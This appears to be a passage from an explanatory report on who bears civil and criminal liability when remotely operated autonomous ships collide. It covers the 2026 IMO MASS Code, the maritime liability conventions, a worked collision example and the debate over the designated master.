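Victims would have to rely on conventions written for ships with crews. Under the 1910 convention, each ship pays in proportion to its fault. If the cause remains in doubt, each side bears its own losses.

If the shipowner is liable for whoever made the mistake ashore, the other ship's owner does not have to prove who it was. This liability is straightforward when the shipowner employs the operator. If the operator works for a separate management company, the shipowner might argue that an independent contractor was at fault. Under the Code, the shipping company should make sure that the centre follows the company's safety management system, which weakens that argument but does not rule it out.

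Responsibility is harder to assign when the cause is a hidden software fault. Suppose the shipowner chose a reputable supplier and tested the system properly, but a flaw that no one had found caused the ship to hit a fishing boat. A court might find that the shipowner was not at fault, and the fishing boat's owner would then have to bear the loss or sue the supplier.

Strict liability, under which the shipowner pays without proof of fault, would close this gap. According to the IMO report, one state wanted the Code's preamble to emphasise liability, including possible strict liability for ships with higher levels of autonomy. The adopted preamble does not mention it.

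Shipowners are strictly liable for most oil pollution. Under the 1992 Civil Liability Convention, which covers oil spilled from tankers, victims cannot normally claim against people who perform services for the ship but are not part of its crew. This would probably protect a remote operator. The 2001 Bunkers Convention, which covers fuel oil from other ships, has no such protection. Its definition of "shipowner" also includes the ship's manager and operator, so a company that runs a remote centre might be strictly liable.

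A separate 1976 convention, with a 1996 protocol, lets shipowners cap their total liability according to the size of the ship. They lose this right if they personally caused the loss, either on purpose or recklessly and knowing that it would probably happen. Employees for whom the shipowner is responsible can also use the cap, but a software supplier probably cannot, which gives victims with large claims a reason to sue the supplier.

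### Who could face charges

Criminal law varies by country, and lawmakers often wrote older statutes on the assumption that seafarers would be on board. In the United Kingdom, the Merchant Shipping Act 1995 made it an offence for a master or seaman to endanger a ship or people through certain kinds of misconduct. As passed, the Act defined a master as anyone, other than a pilot, with command or charge of a ship, which could include someone ashore. It defined a seaman as someone working "on board". This offence might therefore not cover a remote operator who was not in charge of the ship, but the general law of manslaughter would still apply.

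In June 2026, British officials were still consulting the industry on the new Code and promising further guidance, according to the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Global cooperation brings breakthrough* (2026).

The United States has a special manslaughter statute for ships, under which captains, pilots and others "employed on" a vessel can be imprisoned for up to ten years if their negligence causes a death. American appeals courts have accepted that ordinary negligence is enough, a lower standard than most manslaughter laws set. Whether someone in an office is "employed on" a vessel is open to argument. When a corporation owns the ship, prosecutors can use the statute against an executive only if that person knowingly and wilfully caused or allowed the misconduct. An executive who approved an inadequate display would therefore probably not be guilty, even though the person at the controls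 can commit the crime through a moment's inattention. The MASS Code, which the US Coast Guard (2026) describes as non-mandatory, does not change this statute.

After a collision on the high seas, UNCLOS allows only the flag state or the person's own country to prosecute the master or anyone else "in the service of the ship". If this phrase covers remote operators, the country where the control centre is located could not prosecute a foreign operator for such a collision, even though the operator made the mistake there.

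Seafarers arrested abroad have some protection in principle. The International Maritime Organization's Legal Committee adopted guidelines on the fair treatment of seafarers detained over alleged crimes (IMO, *Legal Committee, 112th session (LEG 112)*, 2025). Remote operators should have the same protection, but it is uncertain whether they count as seafarers.

### The Legal Committee's position in late 2026

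The Legal Committee is responsible for IMO's liability conventions. In 2024 it postponed work on liability for autonomous ships because the Code was unfinished and the regime was not mature enough, according to *Report from the Legal Committee (LEG 111)* by IUMI, the marine insurers' association. Under an earlier plan, described in Haynes Boone's *New Roadmap from IMO for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, the committee would have adopted treaty amendments, or agreed on how to interpret the treaties, by spring 2027.

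The committee has since revised the plan twice. In April 2026 it declined to set up a working group on autonomous ships for its next session because it considered this premature before the Code was final, according to the *LEG 113 Meeting Summary* (2026) from LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's ship registry. Governments adopted the Code a month later. For now, courts have to apply the existing conventions to remote operation without international guidance.

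### A collision with 40 seconds to act

Suppose an uncrewed cargo ship of 5,000 gross tonnage is steering itself while an operator supervises it from a centre run by a separate management company. A fishing boat turns across its path. The ship's software raises an alert 55 seconds before the last moment when a turn can prevent a collision. But the operator's display is 15 seconds behind and doesn't show the delay, so the operator has only 40 seconds.

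The written procedure requires the operator to take over "if the automation does not resolve the situation" but sets no time limit. The operator waits 20 seconds for the software to turn the ship, then needs another 30 seconds to understand the situation, take control and order the turn. The order comes ten seconds too late, and the ship sinks the boat, injuring two people.

The operator needed 50 seconds to respond but had only 40. If the display had been prompt, the operator would have had 55 seconds, and a clear instruction to take over at once would have reduced the time needed to 30 seconds. Correcting either problem would have prevented the collision, so investigators could not reasonably treat the operator's response as the only cause.

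| Party | What investigators could ask |
|---|---|
| Operator | Was it reasonable to wait under this procedure? Was the operator distracted or tired? |
| Master | Did the master know about the delay? Did the alert reach the master, and could the master have intervened? |
| Shipping company | Why did it accept a design that left so little time? Did it test the procedure with ordinary operators? |
| Centre's management company | Did it measure the delay on its screens? Who wrote the instruction, and who checked it? |
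| Software supplier | Did it know that the display could fall behind? Why did the screen not mark old data? |

On these facts, the operator has the best defence, because waiting followed from a natural reading of the procedure. The two companies have a weaker defence, because a timed rehearsal would have revealed the problem before the ship sailed. Anyone applying the European risk method would also look for underlying causes in the display and the procedure.

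Different facts could change who is to blame. If the operator had been watching a film, the wait would look like neglect. If the supplier had warned the centre about the delay in writing, most of the supplier's share of the blame would pass to the centre's managers. If operators had reported the delay to the master the week before, investigators would ask why the ship was still sailing.

The compensation claim would be simpler. The convention's general limit for property claims, under the figures adopted in 2012, would be

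$$1{,}510{,}000 + (5{,}000 - 2{,}000) \times 604 = 3{,}322{,}000$$

in special drawing rights, the International Monetary Fund's unit of account. Suppose that the boat was worth 2 million units, the ship's damage came to 0.5 million, and a court put 80 per cent of the fault on the ship because the boat had also kept a poor lookout. The shipowner would owe 1.6 million and the boat's owner 0.1 million, so the shipowner would pay the difference of 1.5 million, well below the limit. The injured people would claim separately under a higher limit. The shipowner could then try to recover money from the management company and the supplier, depending on their contracts.

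The injured people might also sue the supplier directly. A European Union directive that covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 treats software as a product. It lets individuals claim for injuries without proving negligence, but they have to show that the software was defective and caused the harm.

### Clear command or a convenient person to blame?

Supporters of the master rule want one person to have final authority. gCaptain presents the designated master as the Code's answer to the worry that nobody would bear command responsibility after an accident. The International Federation of Shipmasters' Associations, the International Transport Workers' Federation and the Nautical Institute have also backed the rule. They co-sponsored the German draft of 2025, which proposed that the master should be responsible in every mode of operation, and should be on board whenever anyone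 else is.

A single master can prevent conflicting orders and stop an unsafe voyage. The survey vessel that capsized after its marine team had warned of bad weather might have returned earlier if someone on that team had held a master's authority.

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can end up responsible for a system they had little control over. She calls this a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator may absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the organisations behind it.

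A road accident illustrates the risk. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but the employee who was supposed to supervise the car later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she was not merely a scapegoat. But they also faulted Uber for poor oversight of its drivers and for doing too little about the complacency that automation causes.

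Supporters of the master rule can reply that the Code gives the master the means to intervene, calls for adequate time and information, and places duties on companies and software developers. This is a good reply where an authority checks those conditions. But a court can easily name the master, while it has no set figure for "ample time" by which to judge a company.

The drafting history supports some of the concern. The German draft also had a provision that designers should not overburden remote operators with too many systems and interfaces. The adopted manning chapter keeps the rules on the master in almost the same words but omits this provision. Chapter 9 has only a general provision that designs should suit their users and the work they do.

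Neves da Luz accepts a human master but warns of a "capability gap", in which someone has operational responsibility without the information, time, authority or means to fulfil it. The test is whether the master could understand the situation, intervene in time and give binding orders, and whether the records can show this afterwards. The gap also affects rescue at sea. Under UNCLOS, states must require masters to help people in distress, but a master ashore cannot pull anyone from the water unless the ship is designed to do so.

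Another legal scholar, Friedman (2026), sees a contradiction in the Code. In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Friedman questions whether any function can be fully autonomous if humans always have to oversee it. Working from an advanced draft, Friedman also suggests that pollution caused by software might fall outside UNCLOS, which defines pollution as something humans introduce into the sea. This second concern seems overstated, because the definition includes pollution that humans introduce "indirectly", and people still build the ship and send it to sea.

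The master rule is useful for deciding who commands the ship, but it is a poor guide to who was at fault. The binding code could state that being the responsible master is not in itself evidence of negligence. National courts would not have to follow this provision, but defence lawyers could cite it.

### From a voluntary code to a binding one

The binding version of the Code may involve a new chapter of SOLAS, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026). Countries party to SOLAS would then have to apply the Code to ships under their flags.

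The planned adoption by July 2030 and entry into force in January 2032 fit the usual cycle for SOLAS amendments, which take effect every four years and must be adopted at least 18 months beforehand. If governments miss the July 2030 deadline, the next regular date for entry into force is 1 January 2036. In May 2026, several delegations already considered the plan unrealistic and suggested 2036. According to the IMO report, the working group called the 2032 date ambitious but kept its 2030 target for adoption, which it may revisit.

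Before then, governments are supposed to gather evidence in the experience-building phase. The working group ran out of time to draft a framework in May, so the Committee invited proposals for its December meeting. The group's draft terms of reference include a reporting template and a shared data repository. One Sea, an industry alliance for autonomous shipping, wants standardised data, strict timelines, and work to identify barriers to new technology. Other delegations warned against putting the 2030 date ahead of the quality of the rules.

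The data governments collect will affect how fairly a binding code can treat operators. Neves da Luz recommends studying near misses and failed attempts to take over as well as accident-free voyages, and testing handovers between centres, weak data links and competing alerts from several ships. Reports of failed takeovers would show how much time operators had. But companies may not submit them if prosecutors or claimants can use them against the people involved, so the framework needs confidentiality rules.

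A mandatory code might not settle who pays. The Legal Committee would still have to decide whether to amend the liability conventions or agree on how to interpret them. Each country would also have to decide whether its criminal law covers an operator who has never been on board.
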